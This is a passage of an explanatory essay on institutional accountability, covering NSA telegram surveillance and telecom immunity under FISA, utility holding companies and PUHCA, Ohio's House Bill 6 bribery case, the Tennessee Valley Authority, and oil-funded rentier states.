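During the Second World War, military censors screened all international telegrams at the telegraph companies' offices and passed those of foreign intelligence targets to the Army. In August 1945 Army representatives asked three companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying telegrams in peacetime. L. Britt Snider investigated the programme as a Senate lawyer in 1975 and was the CIA's inspector general when he wrote *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, which uses the Army's own memoranda to describe the companies' replies. ITT refused at first, but gave way after hearing that the presidents of the other two companies would cooperate if the attorney general, Tom Clark, said the operation was "not illegal". The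 Army then began collecting telegrams without any opinion from Clark.

The companies had good reason to worry, because Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited telegraph employees from divulging the contents of messages. According to an Army memorandum written more than a year into the programme, each company had told only two or three people about it because of these legal doubts.

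In 1947 the companies asked for protection from prosecution. In December the defence secretary, James Forrestal, said he was speaking for President Truman and promised that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 he privately asked the chairmen of the two judiciary committees in Congress to amend section 605. The Senate committee let its chairman decide whether to send the amendment to the full Senate, and he never did because the Defense Department did not want a debate there. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the promise in 1949. Senate investigators later found no evidence that the companies ever asked again.

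RCA and ITT handed over the vast majority of their international traffic. Western Union sorted its own and supplied only the telegrams of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. At first the government received paper tapes and microfilm, and clerks picked out foreign targets by the codes in the headings. They could not have searched the contents of so many telegrams. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had run SHAMROCK since 1952. When RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the agency became able to search the telegrams by computer for any name it chose.

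The NSA kept a "watch list" of such names. In the early 1960s it used the list to follow Americans' travel to Cuba and threats to the president. From 1967 it added people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements, and by 1973 the list included 600 Americans. In SHAMROCK's last years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. Company executives had agreed to help find foreign targets. The NSA never told the companies that it was also selecting Americans' messages, and investigators found no sign that any company had asked.

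### How the Senate found it

In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate the intelligence agencies. Snider and a colleague, Peter Fenn, investigated the NSA and for months found nothing. Retired employees complained about parking spaces but reported no abuses. The two Senate committees that funded the agency each had one staff member cleared to know about it, and neither staff member had heard of any abuses.

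In May the committee received about 800 pages in which CIA employees had recalled their agency's abuses. One passage mentioned a New York office the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The NSA did not answer Snider's questions for weeks, then offered to brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican, John Tower. It briefed Snider after *The New York Times* reported in August that the agency had eavesdropped on Americans. By then the defence secretary had ended the telegram programme.

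President Ford telephoned senators to try to stop them from publishing the report, and his attorney general, Edward Levi, asked them in particular not to name the companies. Several senators asked why information should be classified because it would embarrass three companies. Much the same question later arose over the Atomic Energy Commission's medical files. The committee voted largely along party lines to publish, and Church read the report into the public record on 6 November 1975. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had voted to publish information that a president said was classified.

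The companies said they could find no written agreement, and only RCA produced a witness who had helped set up the arrangement. The Army's 1945 memoranda turned up at the NSA in March 1976, after the investigation had closed, and nine more documents at the National Archives a month later. Snider found the timing highly suspicious. He also doubted that the companies had no papers about something that had occupied their top executives for at least four years, but he had no time to pursue it.

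### The 1978 Act

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The government now generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Officials must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and must propose ways to limit what they collect about Americans. The attorney general can still approve some surveillance without an order, chiefly of lines that only foreign powers use.

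The Act also gave companies firmer protection than Forrestal's assurances. A carrier would be immune from lawsuits if it held a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general that the law required no warrant and that the government had met every legal requirement. An executive unsure about a request could insist on one of these documents.

The court is a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question officials and refuse their requests. But it normally hears only the government's side and its orders are classified, so the public depends on judges whose work it can rarely see. Snider, writing before September 2001, thought the reforms had worked and wrote that the NSA had since been especially scrupulous about Americans' communications.

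### AT&T's room in San Francisco

In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without FISA orders. *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005 and reported that telecommunications companies had helped. Bush said that the programme covered only al-Qaeda's communications with one end outside the United States.

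Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described something much broader. He had worked at the company's exchange on Folsom Street in San Francisco, and he brought out internal documents about its fibre-optic internet lines. They showed that a splitter divided the light in the lines and sent a full copy of the traffic to a room that ordinary technicians could not enter. A splitter cannot select particular messages, so it copied ordinary people's communications along with any from terrorism suspects. Klein linked the room to the NSA partly through what colleagues told him, and he could not say what the equipment inside kept or threw away. His evidence was therefore stronger on how much AT&T copied than on how much the government read.

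The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers on 31 January 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. EFF describes Klein's evidence as undisputed, though the government never confirmed what the room was for. The government joined the case and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss it because its subject was a state secret. He refused that July, reasoning that officials and AT&T had already said too much in public for the subject to be secret. By October 2007 he had more than forty suits against various companies before him, together seeking hundreds of billions of dollars.

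### How a certification ended the suits

Congress ended these suits with section 802 of the FISA Amendments Act, which became law on 10 July 2008. A court had to dismiss a suit against anyone accused of helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified at least one of five things:

1. The company had acted under an order of the surveillance court.
2. It had acted under a written certification or request of a kind that older laws already recognised.
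3. It had acted under a directive that surveillance law authorised.
4. It had helped with a counter-terrorism programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and had a written request saying that the president had authorised the activity and that officials had determined it to be lawful.
5. It had not given the alleged help at all.

On 19 September 2008 the government filed public and classified certifications by the attorney general, Michael Mukasey. In the public one he denied the "alleged dragnet" and said that every claim fell within at least one of the five grounds. He gave his reasons in the classified ones, which Judge Walker read but the customers and their lawyers could not see. The judge had to accept the certifications if "substantial evidence" supported them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The customers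 could submit public evidence and argue about the law, but the judge could not reveal which ground applied.

If one company had copied everything for the NSA and kept the letters asking it to do so, and another had refused, the suits against both would end with the same public order, so customers could not tell which company had protected them. The fourth ground also allowed the judge to end a suit without deciding whether the surveillance was legal, if he found adequate evidence that the president had authorised a programme to prevent terrorism and that a letter had told the company that officials considered it lawful.

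Walker (2009) dismissed the suits in June 2009, noting in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* that only the executive branch could activate this immunity. The companies' protection therefore depended on the same government that had asked for their help. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the law on 29 December 2011. Its opinion, FindLaw's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, stresses that customers could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

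Customers also failed in their parallel case against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*. A judge first dismissed it in January 2010 because they had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The appeals court revived the case on the day it upheld the immunity law, but a judge dismissed it again in 2019, largely because the customers could not prove, without secret evidence, that the NSA had collected their messages. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. Congress had also barred states in 2008 from investigating the companies' alleged help, so state commissions that had regulated telephone prices for a century could not ask whether a company had handed over its customers' calls.

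### Would more carriers have helped?

If every company has a one in ten chance of refusing a secret request, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three refuses is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%.$$

If thirty companies of equal size each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to cooperate, the chance that at least one refuses is about 96 per cent. On average the government still gets 90 per cent of the traffic, as it would with fewer companies and the same chance of refusal. Having more companies therefore makes a refusal much more likely without protecting most customers, unless the company that refuses also alerts the public or a court. Companies may also influence each other's decisions. ITT dropped its refusal in 1945 when it heard that its competitors would cooperate.

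Qwest is the best-known example of a company refusing to cooperate. It had bought one of the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T and provided local telephone service in fourteen western states. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA records of their customers' calls, while Qwest had declined. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until 2002, said Nacchio had refused because the government had no warrant or other legal authority. Seven weeks later the newspaper said it could not confirm that Verizon or BellSouth had contracted to supply such records in bulk, which makes the contrast with Qwest less certain.

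In court papers unsealed in 2007, Nacchio claimed that the NSA had approached Qwest in February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, and had withheld contracts after he refused. He was fighting insider trading charges at the time, and the claim helped explain his optimism about Qwest's income when he sold his shares. A jury convicted him that year without hearing most of the classified evidence, so no court tested his claim of retaliation. The published papers also do not make clear what the NSA had asked for.

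Even if Qwest did refuse, its customers got limited protection, because AT&T also had a record of any call they made to an AT&T customer. Qwest did not tell the public, who learned of the refusal from a newspaper four years after Nacchio had left. Yahoo resisted more formally by challenging an order under a temporary 2007 surveillance law. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in 2008, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. Having separate companies meant that more of them could refuse the government, but without a public forum neither refusal could start a debate.

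### Who should bear the liability

Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, told Snider in 1975 that the telegraph companies had acted out of patriotism and trusted official assurances. He said that none of them had been paid, and that other companies would stop cooperating if the Senate exposed them. Snider largely agreed at the time and recommended not naming them. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy.

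The Senate Intelligence Committee defended immunity in 2007 on similar grounds. A telephone company cannot check a claim about a secret threat, and it may have only hours to respond. The committee also pointed out an unfairness in court. The government treated the companies' involvement as a state secret, so even a company with a valid order could not produce it to defend itself. Immunity for the companies still left the government, which had designed the programme, open to lawsuits.

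But the companies of 2001 were in a different position from those of 1945. FISA had specified for more than twenty years which documents would protect them. A company with a court order or a proper certification could have relied on one of the first three grounds in section 802, so only companies that had accepted something less needed the fourth. According to the committee's report, the letters normally stated that the attorney general had found the programme lawful, but one, covering less than sixty days, cited only the president's lawyer. A company with a large legal department has a weaker claim to good faith if it didn't ask why that letter failed to cite the attorney general.

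Congress could have protected the companies from paying damages without ending the lawsuits. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed replacing the companies with the government as defendant, so that taxpayers would pay any damages and a court could still rule on the surveillance. The Senate rejected the proposal in February 2008. Even if it had passed, courts might still have dismissed the cases to protect state secrets.

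Snider reports that relations between companies and intelligence agencies endured after 1975, with more lawyers and written agreements, despite the fear that exposure would end cooperation and despite customers' lawsuits against the telegraph companies. The threat of liability still matters to companies. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, Senator Mark Warner told reporters in June 2026 that a couple of major companies had threatened in 2024 to stop participating, when their legal protection was about to expire. He thought they did not mind taking part "as long as they get indemnification". This supports the Senate's argument for immunity, but it also means that the prospect of lawsuits is one of the few things that make a company question a secret request.

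### Surveillance law in late 2026

The 2008 Act also added section 702 to FISA, which requires companies to cooperate where they had previously done so informally. Each year the surveillance court approves general procedures for collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies then choose the targets without a separate order for each one, and direct American communications companies to hand over the messages. A company can challenge a directive before the court, but if the court orders it to comply and it refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant.

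Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire, and that companies remain protected from lawsuits until then. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

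By mid-November the administration was asking Congress to renew the law before newly elected members took office in January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill. The main dispute is whether searches for information about Americans should require a warrant. The FBI says it made 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022, but the count may be incomplete. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, describes press reports of an unpublished ruling by the surveillance court. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

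The lapse has also made officials worry again about whether companies will cooperate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a hearing in November that collection had not fallen substantially since June, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. But he wanted Congress to renew the law soon, in case internet companies stopped cooperating.

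## Holding companies and public ownership in electricity

A household in the 1920s usually bought its electricity from a local company with published prices. Often a holding company, whose main business is owning controlling shares in other companies, owned the local firm, and a second holding company owned the first. By the end of the decade, the sixteen largest holding-company groups controlled more than three quarters of American electricity generation. A telephone commission could at least work out that AT&T controlled its local Bell company, but an electricity commission might have authority over only the lowest company in a chain that spanned several states.

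### Where the commissions' authority stopped

Georgia, New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and more than twenty states soon followed. According to the Cato Institute's history of electricity regulation, the Wisconsin law, which other states copied, let the state's commission fix prices, keep out competitors, and control new capacity and the sale of securities.

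Those powers applied to the operating company, which ran the power stations and wires. Suppose a utility in Kentucky paid a management fee to an affiliated company in Chicago. The Kentucky commission could refuse to let the utility pass an excessive fee on to customers. But, as with Western Electric's prices, it had no authority to inspect the Chicago company's books to find out what the service had cost.

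The Supreme Court exposed another gap in regulation in 1927. A Rhode Island company was selling power at a loss to a utility across the border in Massachusetts, and Rhode Island's commission tried to raise the price. The court held that only Congress could regulate such a sale. Congress did not act for another eight years, and until then nobody regulated the price of power that one company sold to another across a state line.

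### How $8,000 could control a $1 million utility

Holding companies also let one person control a great deal of property with very little money. For example, a utility with $1 million of capital might raise 60 per cent of it by selling bonds and other non-voting securities, and 40 per cent by selling voting shares. Control requires just over half of the voting shares, or fewer if the other owners are scattered. A majority would therefore cost about 20 per cent of the capital, or $200,000.

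A promoter who doesn't have $200,000 can form a holding company to buy the stake. If the holding company raises its $200,000 in the same proportions, he needs only 20 per cent of that, or $40,000. A second holding company can buy that stake in turn, and he can control it with $8,000:

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = \$8{,}000$$

Other people have supplied the remaining $992,000, but the promoter can still choose the utility's directors, who decide what it builds and who it buys from.

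This arrangement gives him a strong reason to prefer fees to dividends. If the utility earns an extra $10,000 and every company passes its share up the chain, other shareholders take half at each of the three levels, and he receives $1,250. If the utility instead pays $10,000 to a service company that he owns outright, he keeps all of it except the cost of providing the service. Under rate-of-return regulation, the fee also counts as an operating cost, so customers pay it unless the commission objects.

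The chain of holding companies was also fragile. If all the non-voting capital consists of 6 per cent bonds and the utility earns $80,000 a year before interest, the promoter makes about 37 per cent on his $8,000. If earnings fall to $50,000, the utility can still easily pay the $36,000 it owes its bondholders. But the first holding company now receives $7,000 and owes its own bondholders $7,200, so it defaults, and the company above it receives nothing.

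Samuel Insull built the best-known group. He had come from London as Thomas Edison's secretary and ran Chicago's electric company from 1892. *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that his boards controlled utilities in 32 states. By a widely repeated estimate, he controlled about $500 million of property with $27 million of equity, or 5.4 per cent. That is similar to the 4 per cent a promoter needs in the invented example with one holding company above the utility. The formula is less realistic for groups with many layers. EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)* mentions groups with as many as ten layers, and in theory ten holding companies above a $1 million utility would let someone control it with two cents. Real groups often held more than the minimum stake, and their upper companies owned many things.

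EBSCO also reports that three groups controlled about 47 per cent of the industry. If they were equal in size, they would have contributed only about 740 points to a national Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a tenth of the contribution from Bell's share of local telephone service. Ownership was much less concentrated in electricity than in telephones, but the top electricity companies were harder to question. Their position outside the states that regulated their utilities mattered more for accountability than their number.

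Holding companies also helped small-town utilities by giving them access to skilled engineers and cheaper loans, and they joined isolated plants into larger systems. The encyclopedia entry says that excessive fees raised electricity rates in the 1920s. But the average household price per kilowatt-hour fell from about 7.5 cents in 1920 to about 6 cents in 1930. Families were using more electricity, and the extra units were usually cheaper, so the average could fall even where a company overcharged. Fees may well have kept prices from falling as fast as costs did.

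### The investigation of 1928 to 1935

In 1928 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the industry. Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana had wanted senators to investigate it themselves, but the companies' supporters preferred the FTC because they expected it to be gentler. The FTC was much tougher than they expected, holding hearings for seven years and publishing 84 volumes, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

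The FTC's investigators could follow a fee across state lines, which no state commission could do. According to the FTC's summary, the main abuses were securities based on inflated asset values, affiliates that overcharged utilities, and financial structures that prevented state oversight. The FTC also documented a long publicity campaign against public ownership, in which the industry's trade association paid professors and pressed publishers to change school textbooks. One of the association's leaders had told members not to worry about the expense because the public would pay it.

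During the Depression, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities outstanding went into bankruptcy or receivership, and 23 others defaulted on their interest. Insull's top companies failed in 1932. He fled to Europe, came back in custody in 1934, and was acquitted in three trials. The Chicago electric company survived, which shows that the trouble lay largely in the holding companies above the utilities.

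### How the 1935 Act broke up the groups

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. The companies fought his bill by flooding Congress with telegrams, until a Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black found that one group had sent many of them in the names of people who knew nothing about it. The Public Utility Holding Company Act became law in August 1935. Congress declared in the Act's opening section that holding companies active in many states were "not susceptible of effective control by any State".

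The Act put these companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a new federal agency that policed the stock market. *Requiem for the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Moeller, 1996) explains the rules in detail. Every holding company had to register unless it was exempt. A registered company needed the SEC's approval to sell securities or buy utility property. It could not borrow from its subsidiaries or sell them services, construction or goods. Other companies in the group could sell these to the subsidiaries only with approval, and the SEC generally required them to charge no more than cost. This removed the profit from the $10,000 fee in the example.

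The break-up rule, which opponents called the "death sentence", required each group to shrink to a single connected system, plus any business reasonably incidental to it. A group could keep another system only if that system could not stand alone without losing substantial economies, lay in the same or adjoining states, and was small enough for local management. The rule also allowed no more than two holding companies above an operating company.

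Two layers would still have allowed a pyramid in which $8,000 controlled $1 million, so Congress also told the SEC to end any structure that distributed voting power unfairly among the owners of a company's securities. Investors who had supplied the other $992,000 could then gain votes in proportion to their stakes.

Most of the large groups refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938. They then had to sell subsidiaries or hand the shares in them to their own shareholders. By 1958 the number of registered holding companies had fallen from 216 to 18. The Act was probably not the only reason. *The great pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues) found that layered groups were common in the 1930s in other American industries as well as electricity. It discusses the ban on utility pyramids along with taxes on dividends between companies, which make every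 extra layer more expensive.

Most households bought power from one local monopoly both before and after the break-up. Afterwards, however, the monopoly's owners and its regulator covered roughly the same territory, and a federal agency could examine the groups that remained. Accountability improved in this respect without any increase in competition, as it had for a time when the FCC investigated AT&T.

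In 1982 the SEC began asking Congress to repeal the Act because it thought the law had largely achieved its purpose. Fifteen holding companies were registered by October 1995. In a report that year, the SEC worried that rules made for "a different era" kept utilities from adapting to new markets. Defenders of the Act could reply that the groups stayed small because the law kept them small. The low number of registered companies is consistent with both views, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

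Congress repealed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Federal and state regulators kept the right to inspect holding companies' books, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of PUHCA 1935* (2006) notes that general laws on mergers and competition still applied. But the repeal removed the limits on holding companies' geographic spread and corporate layers, as well as the ban on registered holding companies contributing to political candidates and parties.

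### Did state commissions lower prices?

All these efforts to help the state commissions rested on the assumption that commissions did some good when they had the facts. Economists accepted this for decades without checking it. Stigler and Friedland tested it in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). About a third of the states still had no electricity commission in the early 1920s, so they could compare prices in states with and without one, allowing for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Regulation seemed to lower prices by less than 5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

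The paper helped persuade a generation of economists to doubt regulation, but Stigler and Friedland had made two errors, which their colleague Sam Peltzman explained in an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993). Researchers comparing two groups of states normally code one group as 0 and the other as 1. Stigler and Friedland coded the regulated states as 10, which made the effect of regulation look a tenth of its proper size. They also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank the estimate by a further factor of 2.3. If both errors applied in full, a true fall in price of 25 per cent would have looked like a fall of about 1.2 per cent.

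Peltzman reran the main tests on the original data and estimated that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The corrected effect was still not statistically significant, so the commissions may have saved customers a great deal of money or none.

Even with correct coding, a comparison of states could mislead, because states chose whether to regulate and may have done so for reasons connected with prices. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, followed prices over time and treated regulation as a choice to be explained. Their model suggests that agencies used their powers when prices, and therefore the companies' profits, were falling. If that also happened before 1920, low prices might have led some states to regulate, and a comparison would wrongly credit the commissions for those prices.

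In 1971 Stigler proposed a theory of why regulators might serve the companies they regulate. A rule that moves money from millions of customers to one company costs each customer little, so few will study it and fewer will organise against it. The company has a large sum at stake, which gives it a strong reason to hire lawyers, make campaign contributions and offer officials jobs. Peltzman and others later extended the theory to account for politicians' need for votes, which means they will not always side with the company. Ohio has since provided an unusually direct example of the influence Stigler described.

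### Ohio's House Bill 6

FirstEnergy is a holding company in Akron, Ohio, with utilities in several states. In July 2019 Ohio's legislature passed House Bill 6, which subsidised two failing nuclear plants owned by a bankrupt FirstEnergy subsidiary. Estimates of the subsidy range from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. A household would pay up to 85 cents a month, or $10.20 a year, which is too little for almost anyone to hire a lawyer over.

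FirstEnergy had secretly put about $60 million into a scheme run by Larry Householder, a Republican legislator. He used the money to elect allies, become speaker of the Ohio House and pass the bill, and then to defeat a campaign for a referendum on it. At the higher estimate, the company spent less than five cents for each dollar of subsidy.

Federal prosecutors brought the case after an investigation that the state utility commission did not help start. FirstEnergy admitted its role in 2021 and paid $230 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. In March 2023 a federal jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the state Republican Party, of racketeering. Householder was sentenced to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in April 2026 (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House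 speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026). Householder's lawyer said he would seek a presidential pardon. Householder also faces state charges. Borges was due for release from a halfway house on 12 November.

Prosecutors have had more trouble with the executives. They accuse Chuck Jones, FirstEnergy's former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its former chief lobbyist, of paying a $4.3 million bribe to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of the state utility commission. If that is true, the company's bribery reached the regulator as well as the legislature. The defence says the payment settled a legal dispute with Randazzo's clients, that Randazzo held no office at the time, and that he stole the money. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died by suicide in 2024.

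After a six-week trial, jurors deliberated for more than eight days without reaching a verdict, according to the Associated Press' *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026). They had split 10 to 2. In June 2026, a grand jury indicted both former FirstEnergy executives again on a combined 22 counts, according to WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026). They also face federal charges, and their state retrial is due in January 2027.

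Whether the House Bill 6 bribery case would go back to court became an issue in November's election for Ohio attorney general. WVXU's *House Bill 6 bribery case is driving this year's Ohio AG race* (2026) reported in August that the Democrat, John Kulewicz, promised to go ahead, while the Republican, Keith Faber, wanted to review the files first. By election day both said they would take the case back to court, according to Tebben's *Democrat Kulewicz claims victory in Ohio Attorney General race*. Kulewicz led by 28,407 votes out of more than 4.5 million in the unofficial count, and Faber conceded.

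Customers lost less than the headline figure because a judge blocked the nuclear charge just before it was due to begin in January 2021, and the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in March. A separate subsidy in the same law, for two old coal plants, continued until 2025 and cost Ohioans hundreds of millions of dollars.

The case proves that a regulated monopoly can buy influence, but not how often this happens. Companies in competitive markets also bribe officials, but a utility has a particular motive because its income depends so heavily on decisions by legislators and commissioners. A second case involved Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago company that Insull once ran. In 2023 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Anne Pramaggiore, and a lobbyist, Mike McClain, of bribing the speaker of the Illinois House. A federal appeals court overturned both convictions in 2026, though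 it called the evidence against them "significant and compelling", according to CBS News' *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026). By August, prosecutors had not decided whether to retry them.

The old ban on political contributions might have made the Ohio payments easier to spot if it had still been in force and covered FirstEnergy. It would not have changed their legality, since bribery was already a crime.

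### The Tennessee Valley Authority

If private owners can corrupt their regulators, the government could own the utility itself. The United States tried this in 1933, when Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, to control floods, improve farming and sell electricity. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) counts the law that created the TVA among the reforms that followed Insull's failure. The TVA now supplies electricity to about ten million people in seven states, mostly through 153 local companies owned by cities and cooperatives.

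The early leaders of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) promised democracy at the "grass roots", by which they meant working through local institutions rather than giving orders from Washington. The sociologist Philip Selznick spent about a year studying the agency in the early 1940s and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. He found that in farming, the local institutions were the state agricultural colleges, their network of county advisers, and the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. The TVA gave these groups control of its farm programme. In return, they defended the agency in Congress, where private power companies wanted to weaken it.

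Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders who might threaten it into its own decision-making, and the outsiders then change the organisation. The TVA answered to a well-organised minority of local people. Its farm staff did little for tenant farmers and largely passed over the colleges for Black students. They also opposed other federal agencies that tried to help poorer farmers, and got the TVA to drop a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

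Selznick's evidence comes mainly from the farm programme, and later scholars have questioned how well it represents the TVA as a whole. He argued that the concessions to farm leaders helped protect the electricity programme, which gave many rural families power for the first time. A critic could call the bargain a betrayal of poor farmers, though a defender could reply that the TVA might not have survived to serve them without it.

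The TVA's board sets its electricity prices. No state commission or federal regulator reviews them, and courts have generally refused to. The TVA also regulates the local companies that buy its power by approving their retail prices. The law requires the TVA's prices to cover its costs and be as low as feasible, but the board judges for itself whether it has complied. In August 2024 it raised its base rates by 5.25 per cent. For a similar increase, a private utility would have had to file its accounts with a commission and face questions from lawyers for its customers.

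The president appoints the nine board members of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. Donald Trump dismissed three in 2025, which left the board for months without enough members to make major decisions. Voters in the Tennessee Valley can therefore punish the TVA only through a president whom the whole country elects, usually on other issues. Congress can change the TVA's law, but it no longer controls the power programme through an annual budget, because the programme has funded itself from sales and borrowing since 1959.

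On 22 December 2008 an earth wall gave way at the TVA's coal-fired plant in Kingston, Tennessee. About 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash covered some 300 acres and ran into the Emory River. Nobody died that night, but the ash wrecked several homes. It was among the largest industrial spills in American history.

The TVA had to answer to congressional committees, which questioned its managers, and to the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which took over supervision of the clean-up. The TVA's own inspector general, whose office is independent of management, reported in 2009 that staff had warned of problems with the ash pile as early as the 1980s. He also found that the TVA had narrowed its consultant's study of the causes with lawsuits in mind. Fear of lawsuits had also determined which medical reports the Atomic Energy Commission released, but at the TVA an official inside the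 agency exposed the practice within months.

Tennessee fined the TVA $11.5 million. In 2012 a federal judge found it liable because employees had not followed its own procedures, and in 2014 it paid $27.8 million to settle with more than 800 property owners. People who sued over nuclear fallout had lost because a statute protected officials' policy choices. In 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously held that this protection did not cover the TVA, and that people could generally sue it over its commercial work as they could a private utility.

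But the TVA has no shareholders, so its customers bore the clean-up cost of about $1.2 billion, which the board decided to recover through electricity prices over fifteen years. That is $80 million a year, or roughly $9 for each person the TVA then served, close to what House Bill 6 would have charged an Ohio household. Many of the workers who cleaned up the ash fell ill and blamed the dust. They sued the contractor, Jacobs Engineering, which denied responsibility, and the case took ten years to settle.

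In February 2014 a pipe broke under an ash pond in North Carolina owned by Duke Energy, a private company, and released up to 39,000 tons of ash into the Dan River, far less than at Kingston. Duke subsidiaries pleaded guilty to crimes under the Clean Water Act and agreed to pay $102 million in fines and environmental payments. They could not charge this to customers, so shareholders lost money in a way that nobody did over Kingston. But North Carolina's commission later allowed Duke to recover from customers much of the far larger cost of cleaning up its ash ponds.

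## Oil, irrigation and rulers who do not depend on taxpayers

The Tennessee Valley Authority does not need Congress to fund its power programme. Similarly, a government that sells enough oil abroad can run the country without asking its people for money, so they lose one of the oldest ways of making rulers explain themselves.

Political scientists call such a government a rentier state. A rent is income beyond the cost of producing something, where the cost includes a normal profit. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to bring to market and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes Hazem Beblawi's widely accepted definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people take part in producing it.

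### From oil income to unaccountable rule

Suppose a ruler needs $10 billion a year and his country has two million households. Without oil revenue, he must collect an average of $5,000 from each in taxes. He has to find out what people earn, and they can hide their income, send it abroad or riot. He may find it easier to let an assembly vote on taxes and inspect his accounts. Many historians think parliaments in early modern England and France gained influence in roughly this way.

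Now suppose foreign buyers pay the ruler $10 billion for oil. He can abolish the tax, and he no longer has to offer anyone an assembly. He can also spend the money on public jobs and subsidies, so that people have more to lose by opposing him. Businesses and unions that depend on his contracts and grants are unlikely to organise against him. If protests start, he can afford a large police force and army.

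Ross calls the effects of low taxes, patronage and dependent social groups the "rentier effect", and the use of force the "repression effect". He also suggests a third possible effect, which the ruler need not plan. An economy can grow on oil without moving many people into schools, factories and offices, where, according to modernisation theory, they would learn to organise and make demands.

Some case studies fit the argument about taxes well. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Laurie Brand found that in Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes had ever produced demands for democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not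 asked for a parliament.

### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Nearly all the early research concerned the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian. Researchers who studied only that region had the selection problem in a severe form. Ross therefore assembled data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, a total of 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated this equation:

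$$\text{Regime}_{t} = a + b_1\text{Oil}_{t-5} + b_2\text{Minerals}_{t-5} + b_3\log(\text{Income}_{t-5}) + b_4\text{Islam} + b_5\text{OECD} + b_6\text{Regime}_{t-5}$$

Oil is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Minerals is the same measure for ores and metals. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the advanced industrial countries. Most of the values come from five years earlier, which makes it less likely that politics caused the oil exports. The full equation also has a term for each year, to allow for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War.

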